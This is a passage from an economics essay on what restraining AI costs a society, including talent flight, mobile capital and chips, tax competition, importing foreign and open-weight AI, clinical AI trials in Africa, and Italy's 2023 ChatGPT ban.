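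*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, a short note by Marc Bara of ESADE Business School, uses a different argument to arrive at physical limits. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers find walking and handling objects harder than mathematics. Bara keeps Restrepo's set-up but assumes that physical tasks take far more compute to automate. If the world's compute has a ceiling, people keep any essential physical task that would take more compute to automate than will ever exist. If compute grows without limit, people keep only the essential physical tasks that no amount of compute can do, and the rest are eventually automated, however much compute they need.

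In Bara's example, cognitive work is automated after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, which would leave an interim of about 80 years. These dates are unreliable because the note gives the world's AI compute as 10²² operations per second and then uses the same number as a yearly total, although a year has about 32 million seconds. Correcting only that error brings the automation of physical work forward to about six years. The example also has only about 500,000 workers, and a realistic workforce would push the date back again. These problems affect the dates but not the condition itself.

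Bara also combines cognitive and physical work with an elasticity of exactly 1, as in the square-root economy, so skilled physical workers would become neither more nor less important as AI advanced. By Kerr's figures, people without degrees emigrate far less than graduates, so if electricians and care workers do the last tasks, talent flight is a smaller danger than it was when scientists were the scarce workers.

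### Work that nobody can check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect people to remain scarce for a reason unrelated to physical work. AI lowers the cost of any task whose result can be measured, but checking that the result is what people wanted takes human time and experience, which do not get cheaper nearly as fast. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and checking becomes the weak link. They reply directly to Restrepo that people will be missed, because an economy that adds AI workers without adding people to check them produces output that looks valuable but isn't.

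They sort work by whether it is cheap to automate and whether people can afford to verify it. Short pieces of text and code are automated first, because a reader can judge them in seconds. The dangerous work is what AI can do for almost nothing but nobody can afford to verify, such as a long project whose mistakes take years to surface. Firms still have a reason to use AI for this work, because they keep the gains but bear only part of the damage.

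Catalini and colleagues also explain why the supply of people who can check AI's work would shrink. Experts learn by doing routine work when they are young, and firms now give that work to AI. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen puts the gap for the most exposed jobs at 19 percent. Senior experts also turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them.

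This is the most worrying of these arguments for a restraining society, because its own inspectors are among the people who check. Departures also become harder to reverse if firms and laboratories have stopped training younger experts. A country that loses a senior toxicologist today can usually promote a younger one. Without new trainees, the world's toxicologists would be a fixed and ageing group, and a country that wanted another would have to recruit one from abroad.

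The argument depends on AI being unable to do the checking. Catalini and colleagues say that an AI trained on the same material as the one it checks will share its blind spots and miss the same errors. That is plausible for systems built in the same way, but could become less true if AI is built differently. Some fields already need little human checking. A computer can confirm a formal mathematical proof, and tests catch many faults in software. Checking remains hard in fields where it takes a long time to learn whether a result is right, such as drug safety, or where people disagree about what a good result is.

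They also describe ways to make checkers less scarce. Tools that summarise an AI's behaviour would let one expert oversee more of it, and simulated practice could train beginners who no longer get routine work. If these succeed, losing any one expert would matter less. How much expert work AI could do alone by late 2026 is a separate empirical question.

### Recruiting in the meantime

If scarce people hold back a richer economy, other countries will compete harder for them. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from February, that "Talented people are the scarce input". His example is radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, so automating that part makes the rest more valuable. Jones expects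 the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can take over all of their work.

The ten-task example suggests how strong the pull abroad could be. In a society without AI, the experts on each task earn a tenth of an output of 1. In a society where AI does the other nine tasks without limit, they would earn 10, a hundred times as much. If AI only multiplied the other nine tasks tenfold, they would still earn about 28 times as much. The gap exists because their home society refuses AI. A society that uses AI as freely as its neighbours pays its last experts the same as its neighbours do, and loses them only if it has closed their field.

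The policy version of this view came before the models. Kerr compares countries to companies, whose access to talent often determines which strategies they can follow, and writes that access to global talent "sets an upper bound" on a country's aspirations. He calls global talent flows essential for attracting leading people to new fields such as AI. Neufeld (2025), who directs immigration policy at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, applies the idea to the United States in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*. The country has 4 percent of the world's people and hopes to lead in technology by drawing on talent from the rest of the world. By Neufeld's figures, immigrants founded 55 percent of America's billion-dollar start-ups and 60 percent of its top AI start-ups, and won 38 percent of its science Nobel Prizes.

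Neufeld contrasts Katalin Karikó, whose work led to mRNA vaccines, with Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish engineer trained at Caltech and MIT. Karikó came to America in 1985, before immigration rules tightened. Arıkan went home when he could not get permanent residence, and the Chinese company Huawei later built on his research for 5G. Neufeld concludes that American policy exported 5G to China. This is an overstatement, because Arıkan's research contributed one component of a standard that many firms developed. But the story shows how one person's departure can benefit a rival decades later.

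Neufeld wants more permanent residence permits, a trial of points-based selection and a government office that scouts for talent abroad. The United States is currently far from recruiting everyone it could. It issues about 140,000 employment-based permits a year, and most go to workers' spouses and children. More than a million people are waiting with approved petitions, some Indian applicants face waits of over 100 years, and only about 37 percent of foreign graduates stay long term. These barriers protect the societies that educated the applicants, including any that practise restraint. If Washington adopted his proposals, those societies would lose more people without changing anything themselves.

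Neither Kerr nor Neufeld discusses an economy in which AI does most cognitive work, and their evidence comes from one in which people did nearly all of it. Shares of start-ups and prizes show who did the work, but not how much of it would have gone undone without them. Their conclusion would apply to an AI economy only if the people countries recruit today have the skills that AI replaces last. A surgeon or an experienced drug reviewer might have such skills. It is less clear that a software engineer does, and Cowen favored recruiting AI researchers on the grounds that they would make other experts less necessary.

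### How long the interim would have to last

People leave gradually unless something forces them out. The leading Chinese AI researchers whom the Carnegie Endowment followed left America at slightly over 2 percent a year. A society that lost its experts in the last task at that rate and trained no replacements would have 11 percent fewer of them after five years. In the ten-task example with one task left, its output would also be 11 percent lower. If restraint tripled the rate, both losses would be 29 percent.

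If the interim lasts two or three years, talent flight would therefore do little harm unless a large group left at once, as in Germany in 1933. An interim of five to ten years is more dangerous, because people have time to leave but a society doesn't have the decade or so it takes to train a surgeon or a senior scientist. In a longer interim, a society could train replacements, provided that beginners still get the work they learn from. If Catalini and colleagues are right that beginners don't get that work, the losses would keep accumulating.

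Jones and Tonetti's projections imply a long wait. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, the last weak links would be automated shortly before 2060. If 2 percent of experts left each year, about half would be gone by then. If AI instead continues the broader historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and the wait outlasts the careers of everyone now working. Jones says the large gains come only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated. Losing researchers could also lengthen the wait, since in the model new ideas automate the remaining tasks. A society that can use ideas from abroad would mostly avoid this delay.

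Others expect the period in which departures hurt to be much shorter. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, puts growth in 2040 at 30 percent or more, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, because the blogger thinks automation will come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. If either is right, the period could be over before many people have left.

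A society can also lengthen the interim by law. As long as it bars AI from an essential profession, it stays in the table row where one task is left.

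## The view that the penalty moves to computing, capital, sites and model access

A third view is that AI may make experts easier to replace, but this does not make the penalty for restraint small. Chips, investment and data centres can leave too, and foreign companies can withdraw their models.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by an economist and a podcaster, supplies the main premise: people care a great deal about where they live and very little about where their capital is located. A tax on capital therefore drives investment abroad much faster than a tax on wages drives workers abroad, which is probably the main reason governments tax capital income more lightly. The essay is about taxes rather than restraint, but any rule that makes capital less profitable in one country gives its owners the same reason to move it elsewhere.

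This view mostly concerns restraint on AI itself. A cap on all compute gives the owners of chips a strong reason to leave, while a country that gives up dangerous virology but welcomes data centres gives them none. A ban on AI in hospitals and law firms falls in between, because it shrinks the home market but data centres can still sell their services abroad.

### What can leave, and how quickly

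The table compares these factors with experts. Apart from the rates for experts and chips, its entries are rough judgements.

| What can leave | How fast | What leaving costs | Who can block it | What those who stay lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | About 2 percent a year among leading Chinese AI researchers in America | Home, family, sometimes a career | Mainly the destination, through visas | Tax, teaching, judgement |
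| Chips | New orders at once; the existing stock loses about 30 percent of its value a year | Little for new chips; shipping and lost work for old ones | Countries that make chips or their parts | Computing under local control |
| Sites and power | Land cannot move; a substitute elsewhere takes years to build | A new building and power supply | Whoever grants permits and grid connections at the new site | Rent, power sales, local tax |
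| Investment money | Days for shares and bonds; as fast as old equipment wears out for the rest | Almost nothing | The home government, through capital controls | Tax, and wages where people need the equipment |
| Owners of the money | Slowly, like experts | Home and family, and any exit tax | The home government's tax rules; the destination's visas | Tax on everything they own |
| Model access | At once | The seller's lost revenue | Rival sellers, or anyone with a published copy of a model | Every service that relied on the model |

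Capital can leave a country without anybody shipping a machine, because owners can invest elsewhere while their old equipment wears out. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5 percent a year and she reinvests all of her returns in the other country, she will have twice as much capital there after around a decade. If capital earns 100 percent a year, as it might in a fully automated economy, this takes less than a year.

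This happens faster with chips. The usual rule of thumb was that equipment loses 5 to 10 percent of its value a year, but Trammell and Patel cite 30 percent for the graphics processors that run AI. At that rate, a country that receives no new chips keeps about half the value of its computing stock after two years and 17 percent after five. Experts leave far more slowly at the rate in the table.

The economist Brian Albrecht explains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that chips lose value quickly mainly because each year's new chips are better, while physical wear might account for only about 5 percentage points a year. The old chips still work, but the country loses its place near the frontier. This loss is easier to reverse than the loss of a generation of toxicologists, which takes decades to rebuild. Because chips have short lives, their owners decide again every few years where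 to put the next generation, and a country that lifts its limits can compete for it.

Trammell and Patel expect automation to make capital more mobile in two further ways. A factory now has to be located where there are workers who can run it. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, at least until land and other natural resources become scarce. Capital might also be used productively in international waters or in space, where no country has jurisdiction. The last possibility is much more speculative than the other two.

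### Who pays when capital can leave

Economists use the term tax competition for governments undercutting each other to attract capital. A standard result is that the burden of a tax falls on whatever cannot leave. Suppose the square-root economy now has capital and labour as its two inputs and produces 100, of which investors and workers each receive 50. Investors can earn the same after-tax return in any country. If one government takes a fifth of capital's income, investors will stay only if capital earns 25 percent more before tax, so they withdraw money until it does, which leaves 64 percent of the capital. Output is then 80, workers earn 40, and capital earns 40, of which the government takes 8. Each dollar still invested earns the same after tax as it did before the tax was introduced, while workers have lost 10, which is more than the 8 the government collects.

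Albrecht uses this result against Trammell and Patel, who want a steep worldwide tax on capital to limit inequality. He argues that capital that easily replaces workers and can move anywhere is also the hardest to tax. The tax hurts workers more when capital earns a larger share of income. If capital earned two thirds of income in the example instead of half, the same tax would lower wages by 36 percent rather than 20.

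A restriction can cost workers more than a tax. If a safety rule raised the return that investors demand by the same 25 percent, workers would lose the same 10 percent and the government would collect nothing. Most rules affect only some kinds of capital, so the real loss would be smaller. The example also leaves out the safety that the society presumably gains.

The example also assumes that machines have to be near the people who use them, which is true of lathes but not of computer chips. If firms can rent computing from abroad at the same price, a law that drives out data centres does not lower the wages of people whose work depends on computing. The burden falls instead on the things the data centres used that can't be moved, such as land, grid connections and nearby power stations, and on the local council's tax base.

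Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in a paper on taxation in an economy transformed by AI, recommend taxing things that cannot move and whose supply is fixed, such as land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits and deposits of rare earths. A tax on these drives nothing away, and the case for it becomes stronger as labour earns less. Trammell and Patel agree, but point out that natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, and a government cannot take more from them than they earn.

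Governments will need some replacement, because taxes on wages cannot raise much when wages are a small part of income. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, as

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)),

where *α* is capital's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when a tax lowers their pay. With *ε* at 0.5, the maximum is 50 percent of output when labour earns two thirds of income, and 9.5 percent when it earns a tenth. The tax that an emigrating expert takes with her therefore matters less to the budget as AI advances, and the capital that leaves matters more.

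Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that a government should subsidise AI at first and start taxing it when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. Their model has no borders. With borders, a government would want to start the tax at roughly the stage when, by Trammell and Patel's reasoning, capital is easiest to move abroad.

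### After the company has built its data centre

Before a company builds, it can get countries to compete for its investment with tax breaks and cheap power. Once it has built, the money is spent, and the host can raise taxes or add conditions. Political scientists call this shift the obsolescing bargain. It is a familiar problem with mines and oil wells, which their owners cannot move.

Suppose a hypothetical new data centre earns $4 billion a year and costs $500 million a year to run. The host could demand almost $3.5 billion a year, and the operator would still do better by paying than by shutting down. Investors anticipate this, so they ask for guarantees or build elsewhere.

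*Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel 2024) describes the same problem for savings in general. Under a well-known theorem, the best tax on capital is zero if people have yet to decide how much to save. That changes once they have made all their saving decisions, because a tax can no longer discourage saving. Real governments always set taxes somewhere between these two points. Korinek and Lockwood, like much of the literature, rule out a one-off levy on existing capital, because owners would see it as expropriation and a government that had promised not to impose one would be tempted to break its promise.

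A government that hosts a data centre has the upper hand over the operator only briefly, whereas one with a copper mine keeps it for as long as the copper lasts. The chips lose about half their value in two years, and the operator can send the replacements to another country. It may even be able to ship out the existing chips, unless the host stops them at the border. The building and its power connection stay behind, and are worth something if another operator wants them.

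A society that places a new limit on AI may therefore seem to lose nothing at first. Companies will mostly keep running the data centres they have already built, because closing them would waste the money spent on them. The loss appears when the chips are due for replacement, perhaps three to five years later. A government that checks for capital flight after one year could easily conclude that there wasn't any.

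### Losing the site and keeping the service

Where computing hardware is located is a separate question from who may use it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a foreign company's data centre sells $1 billion of computing a year to customers in the host country. It spends $600 million on chips made abroad and pays $150 million to foreign shareholders, $150 million to local workers and power companies, and $100 million in local tax. If the data centre moves abroad and the customers keep buying from it, the country loses the $100 million in tax and whatever part of the $150 million the workers and power companies cannot earn elsewhere. The $750 million for chips and shareholders was never the country's income, just as most of the emigrating engineer's pay was never income to the people she left behind.

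The government may be able to recover some of the tax. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish a tax on computing hardware, which discourages investment, from a tax on AI services, charged where they are consumed, which works like value-added tax. The tax on services depends on where the customer is, so a company should not be able to avoid it by moving its servers, provided the state can make foreign sellers pay. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, propose a global tax regime that would let countries tax transactions within their borders, partly because a few "superstar" firms in powerful countries may serve the whole world.

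The more serious loss is control. A government can inspect a data centre on its own soil, cut off its power or, in an emergency, take it over, but it cannot do the same to one abroad. A society with no data centres at home therefore has less to bargain with if a supplier raises prices or stops service.

Access to a model can disappear faster than any of the other factors if the developer hasn't published its weights, the trained parameters that make it work. The company that runs the model, or that company's government, can end access with a single decision. Once the weights are published, nobody can take the copies back, and a society with enough hardware can keep running the model even if the developer objects to its laws.

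Competition between sellers gives some protection to a society that builds no AI of its own. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how American AI might tell German workers how to use German factories to build better machines. A single company selling all such AI could charge enough to take most of the gains, but if several companies competed, the German firms might keep most of them. An American ban on selling AI abroad would cost American companies a great deal of revenue and might drive their customers to Chinese rivals. So a society without its own AI has a strong interest in there being several foreign suppliers, preferably in more than one country.

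### Whether the gap becomes permanent

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import equipment and methods developed elsewhere and employ underused workers to use them. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that labour-saving AI could stop or reverse this catch-up. Trammell and Patel go further, arguing that after full automation, countries' incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to their starting capital. They make a partial exception for countries with useful natural resources, such as the Gulf states, where American firms are building data centres because of the oil.

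This would make the effects of restraint much harder to undo. If a society limits AI for five years and its capital stays constant while its neighbours' capital grows by 20 percent a year, it would end the pause with 40 percent as much capital as they have, assuming they started equal. In the past, it could have expected to close the gap by copying them, but if catch-up growth has ended, the gap would remain.

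*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, an IMF working paper by Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), models two regions that differ only in productivity. Money can move between them, but workers cannot. When "robots", which include AI, suddenly become twice as productive, they save the most money where wages are high, so savings flow from the poorer region to the richer one. If robots replace workers very easily (an elasticity of substitution of 3), the poorer region's output falls for a time.

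But the people who sent their savings abroad still own what they bought, so in the long run the poorer region consumes more than it produces. In a version of the model where money cannot cross the border, the poorer region escapes most of the disruption but also loses almost all of the long-run gain in consumption. A society that holds back could likewise refuse data centres at home and own shares in them abroad. It would lose output but keep some of the income, as long as the shareholders stayed. Capital controls would keep the money at home, where the restraint would limit its returns.

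One reason for caution is that direct evidence for such a high elasticity is scarce, as Alonso and colleagues admit. The poorer region in their analysis also uses few robots because wages are low, whereas a restraining society uses few because of its laws, although savers respond to returns in either case. Ordinary savers may also be unable to buy shares in the relevant companies. Trammell and Patel point out that large private investors own much of the new AI industry, and that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. A sovereign wealth fund could probably invest in these firms, but a teacher's pension might not be able to.

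Taxing AI capital can also widen the gap with a neighbour that doesn't tax it, even if no capital moves. In the later stage of Korinek and Lockwood's analysis, AI companies reinvest nearly everything and people benefit only through the tax, but taxing more now leaves less capital to grow. The best tax is about 4 percent of the capital each year in their simplest case, and 11 percent under another common assumption about people's patience. If untaxed capital grows by 20 percent a year, after ten years the neighbour has 1.5 times as much capital as a society that takes 4 percent, and about three times as much as one that takes 11 percent.

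Forethought considers an even more extreme divergence, in which growth itself speeds up as an economy gets bigger. Its illustration uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time in years and *k* sets the speed. With *k* at 0.01, a country that starts at 2 reaches 10 after forty years, while one that starts at 1 reaches only 1.67. A twofold lead has become a sixfold lead.

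Forethought raises objections to this argument that are at least as relevant to restraint as the argument is. If countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of the country, and a leader with a quarter of the world's output could not outgrow the other three quarters if they traded with each other. No country makes everything it needs, and followers can copy what the leader has to discover. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small society that stays inside a large trading bloc would therefore lose much less than the equation suggests, though it would still depend on the bloc's willingness to share.

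A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that leaks and spying will become much rarer once AI does the research, because no person will know the secrets. If so, emigrants could no longer carry important methods to a rival, which would remove one of the oldest harms of talent flight. A society that had fallen behind would also be unable to catch up by hiring its rival's engineers.

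Albrecht questions whether the gap would last. Capital can accumulate forever only if each additional machine always earns more than investors require. If chips lose 30 percent of their value a year and savers want 3 percent on top, each new chip must earn more than 33 percent a year, however much capital already exists. He considers this a demanding condition. If returns eventually fall below that rate, the leaders stop accumulating, and a society that started late can keep building until it has as much capital as they do. The five-year pause would then delay its prosperity without permanently reducing it.

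### Whether chips are easier to govern than people

The mobility of capital is a problem for a society that restrains itself alone. If many societies do it together, capital might be easier to control than people. An expert can take her knowledge across a border, and a free country cannot forbid her to leave. A large data centre is hard to hide, because it needs a big building, a great deal of electricity and equipment that costs billions of dollars. Its chips come from a supply chain with essential steps in several countries. Forethought notes that no country could make advanced chips alone without a large short-term loss of output, and that America would have to rediscover everything that the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines. America and its allies already restrict exports of AI chips. Governments that agreed on a limit could withhold chips from countries that ignored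 it.

Pressure of this kind has a precedent in finance. In 2010 the United States passed a law that threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel doubt that this would work in an automated economy. Tax havens are small today because their populations are small, so other countries can punish them at little loss to themselves. A country that attracted most of the world's robots and chips might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. They have some hope that AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce. Their argument suggests that a joint limit on compute has a better chance if governments agree on it before any haven has grown large.

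A joint limit on compute avoids one of Albrecht's objections to a worldwide capital tax. He points out that even if every country taxed capital equally, savers could escape the tax by saving less, so less capital would exist. That is a serious problem for a tax meant to help workers, but a joint limit is meant to reduce the amount of compute.

Better algorithms are a bigger difficulty. If they keep improving as fast as they did between 2014 and 2023, a developer could train a given model on a smaller cluster each year, which inspectors would find harder to detect. Running a finished model is harder still to police, because the work can be spread over many ordinary sites and nobody can recall published weights. Chip controls are therefore better suited to limiting the development of the most advanced AI than to banning the use of AI.

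Joint control also depends on which countries take part. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines from a country that broke an agreement. Most countries supply nothing that the chip industry couldn't buy elsewhere. Unless countries with irreplaceable suppliers joined them, their limits would apply only to chips on their own territory.

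## The view that foreign AI can stand in for the experts who left

On this view, a country that loses an expert can buy expertise from foreign AI providers, just as it can still buy the output of data centres that have moved abroad. The loss would then cost it no more than the price of having foreign AI do her work. The World Bank's advice that most countries should adopt AI others have built is a mild version of this view.

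The invented engineer produced $200,000 of work a year and kept $100,000 of it after tax, which left $100,000 for the people around her. If foreign AI can do her whole job for $20,000 a year, the people she left behind now have $180,000. They are better off as long as the AI costs less than her after-tax pay of $100,000. Most of the gain goes to her old employer at first, so the rest of the country benefits only if the government taxes the profits or competition brings down prices. The comparison also slightly overstates the benefit of her leaving, because the AI would have cost the same if she had stayed, and she might have found other useful work.

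### Three ways to import expertise

A hospital or ministry can pay a foreign provider for each question it sends to a model. To do so, it needs an internet connection, foreign currency and staff who can ask the questions, and it has to let some of its data leave the country.

A country can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own hardware, where the developer can neither see the questions nor switch the model off. This takes chips, electricity and engineers to keep the system running, but not the much scarcer researchers who could train such a model. The best open-weight models are large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter, a single copy fills the memory of twenty 140-gigabyte chips.

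A country can also buy a finished service that a foreign firm produced with AI, such as a scan report, a contract or software. The buyer needs no chips and may not even know that AI was involved, but the law has to accept work from people or machines that no domestic regulator has licensed. Penda Health, a Kenyan company with 16 clinics, comes close to this arrangement. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clinics keep their records in an Indian company's software, which sends notes without patients' identities to an OpenAI model that returns advice.

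| What the society gives up | Paying a foreign provider | Running an open-weight model at home | Buying finished services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building advanced AI | Open | Open, unless the limit also covers the computers that run models | Open |
| Using AI, everywhere or in some professions | Closed for the barred work | Closed for the barred work | Closed if the law asks how the service was made |
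| A dangerous technology other than AI | Open outside the forbidden field | Open outside the forbidden field | Open outside the forbidden field |

The view best fits a society that only refuses to build AI, since the experts it drives out make something it can import. A society that gives up dangerous virology has to stop imported models from helping with the banned experiments. This is easier when a provider refuses such requests than when people run a downloaded model without outside monitoring.

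A society that bans the use of AI will have trouble with finished services from abroad, because a legal opinion looks much the same whether a person or an AI drafted it. The ban will either let in work done by foreign AI or have to cover imports as well.

### What a fixed level of skill costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how quickly the price of reaching given scores on six tests fell between April 2023 and March 2025. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. Across all the scores, the yearly fall ranged from ninefold to 900-fold. Epoch cautions that the steepest falls came at the end of the period and might not last.

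Other measures show slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of getting a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only about threefold on a harder set from a competition. Expert work that costs $100 today would cost $31 a year later at the slowest of these rates, $11 at Epoch's slowest rate and $2.50 at the rate for GPT-4's science answers.

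These figures are for a fixed level of skill. *The Price of Progress* also finds that running the most capable models has become more expensive, partly because newer models do much more reasoning before they answer. A society that wants only the competence of last year's best model therefore pays less each year, while one that wants the best available model may pay more.

### How far behind the open models are

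Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by a fairly steady amount. In October 2025 Epoch put the average lag at around three months. In May 2026 it estimated the lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Eight points is also about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, so the lag in months depends a good deal on which closed model is used for comparison.

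The lag also varies by skill. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking and computer security. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. By an August 2025 estimate, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less, which matters for a society with few data-centre chips.

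For ordinary expertise these delays hardly matter. A model that can draft a sound contract clause can still do so after a better model appears elsewhere, and the clause stays sound. The lag only postpones when a society can first import a skill. RedMonk (2026), a firm of software-industry analysts, reports that both open and closed models had more or less solved a test of grade-school mathematics within 16 months of GPT-3.5's attempt in December 2022. After that, the lag no longer mattered on that test.

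More demanding work seems to be following the same course. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. It says nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work. Paid work is a better guide here than test scores, though the paper's judgement covers programming and similar computer work, not medicine or law.

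Rivalry is different, because success depends on being better than the other side. A bank whose defences depend on an open-weight model faces attackers who can download the same model and may have one that is six months newer. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on users who had not yet received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A society that relies on imported AI could therefore be well supplied with accounting and translation but still be weak wherever it has an opponent, and its own security experts would be among the people it would most need to keep.

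### Clinics with few doctors

The closest thing to a test of this view comes from clinics in poorer countries, some of which lack doctors partly because of emigration. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD.

Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers with narrow training. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) gathered 5,609 clinical questions from 101 of them. Local doctors and nurses and five AI models answered the questions, and expert reviewers scored the answers to 506 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Every model scored higher than the clinicians, and the best, Google's Gemini-2, outscored the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English but still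 outscored the clinicians. Part of their advantage may come from longer answers, since the clinicians wrote briefly and scored poorly for leaving things out.

A doctor's answer cost $5.43, which is probably more than it would cost in a permanent service, and an AI answer in Kinyarwanda cost $0.0044. If every health worker in Rwanda asked one question each working day, they would ask about 15 million questions a year. At those prices, doctors' answers would cost about $81 million a year and the AI's about $66,000.

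Better answers did not clearly lead to healthier patients in a Kenyan trial. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda Health to work with or without AI advice. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do most of the work of a family doctor. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of the AI group and 2.0 percent of the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favours the AI, but the plausible effects range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

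Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinical officer had AI advice. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, while the AI cost 4 cents. Because there were so few failures to prevent, the trial could have detected only a large effect on the failure rate.

It also offers a reason why good advice may not reach the patient. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had warned of a serious problem, and they rated 92 percent of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed it in full only a fifth of the time, and the experts thought their decision was justified in only 28 percent of cases. In the earlier safety review of the same clinics, 115 of 1,469 records contained harmful advice from the AI, and the clinicians' final notes included 67 of those harmful suggestions, though follow-up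 found no patient harmed. People with less training than a doctor do not seem very good at judging which advice to take.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found much the same at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In 660 visits, 21 health workers wrote a care plan, received AI comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined the same patient and, in the 491 visits where the random labelling worked, judged the two versions without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and said the AI was helpful. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed no increase in detected malaria, urinary infections or anaemia.

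This result is a reason for caution about the Rwandan scores, which also came from experts reading text. Health workers missing symptoms doesn't fully explain the gap, because the AI's advice closed only a small part of it even when the AI received the symptoms the doctor had noted. Abaluck and colleagues also cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which sending one more doctor to a public clinic did improve care and patients' health.

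Already qualified doctors may gain more. AcademicJobs' *Cheap AI Chatbots Transform Medical Diagnoses in Low-Resource Areas* describes second-hand a trial in Pakistan in which doctors' diagnostic accuracy rose by 34 percentage points when they used GPT-4o. If the result holds up, it suggests that AI makes the remaining doctors more effective, which helps a society that has lost some of its doctors more than one that has lost nearly all of them.

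Few studies test AI working alone. UNSW (2025), an Australian university, describes one that ran 384 trials with simulated patients who had unstable angina or asthma. The Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot diagnosed 77 percent correctly and outperformed Chinese primary-care providers, but it ordered unnecessary laboratory tests in 92 percent of consultations and inappropriate drugs in 58 percent. A health service that replaced its doctors with such a system would bear the expense of unnecessary tests and expose patients to side effects from inappropriate drugs.

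All of these trials used models from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones should give better advice. None measured what happens to real patients when the doctor is gone and a nurse with AI takes over. A trial in two Indian districts comes closer to testing this by comparing ordinary doctor-led care with treatment planned by nurses using AI. Clinical Trials Finder's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Model (LLM)-Enabled Nurse Treatment Planning* lists the trial as having begun in January 2026, with 672 patients, and as still recruiting.

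### Italy without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT after finding that it broke privacy law. Italians had no official access for about four weeks. The ban let economists observe what happens when a rich country loses an AI service overnight while its neighbours keep it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates a much smaller immediate fall in productivity, 8.7 percent. *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI* uses data on 36,000 GitHub users and finds that the less experienced Italians at first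 produced more and better code without ChatGPT, perhaps because it had been distracting them or giving them faulty answers they couldn't recognise. These estimates differ too much to settle on a figure for the ban's effect on programmers' productivity.

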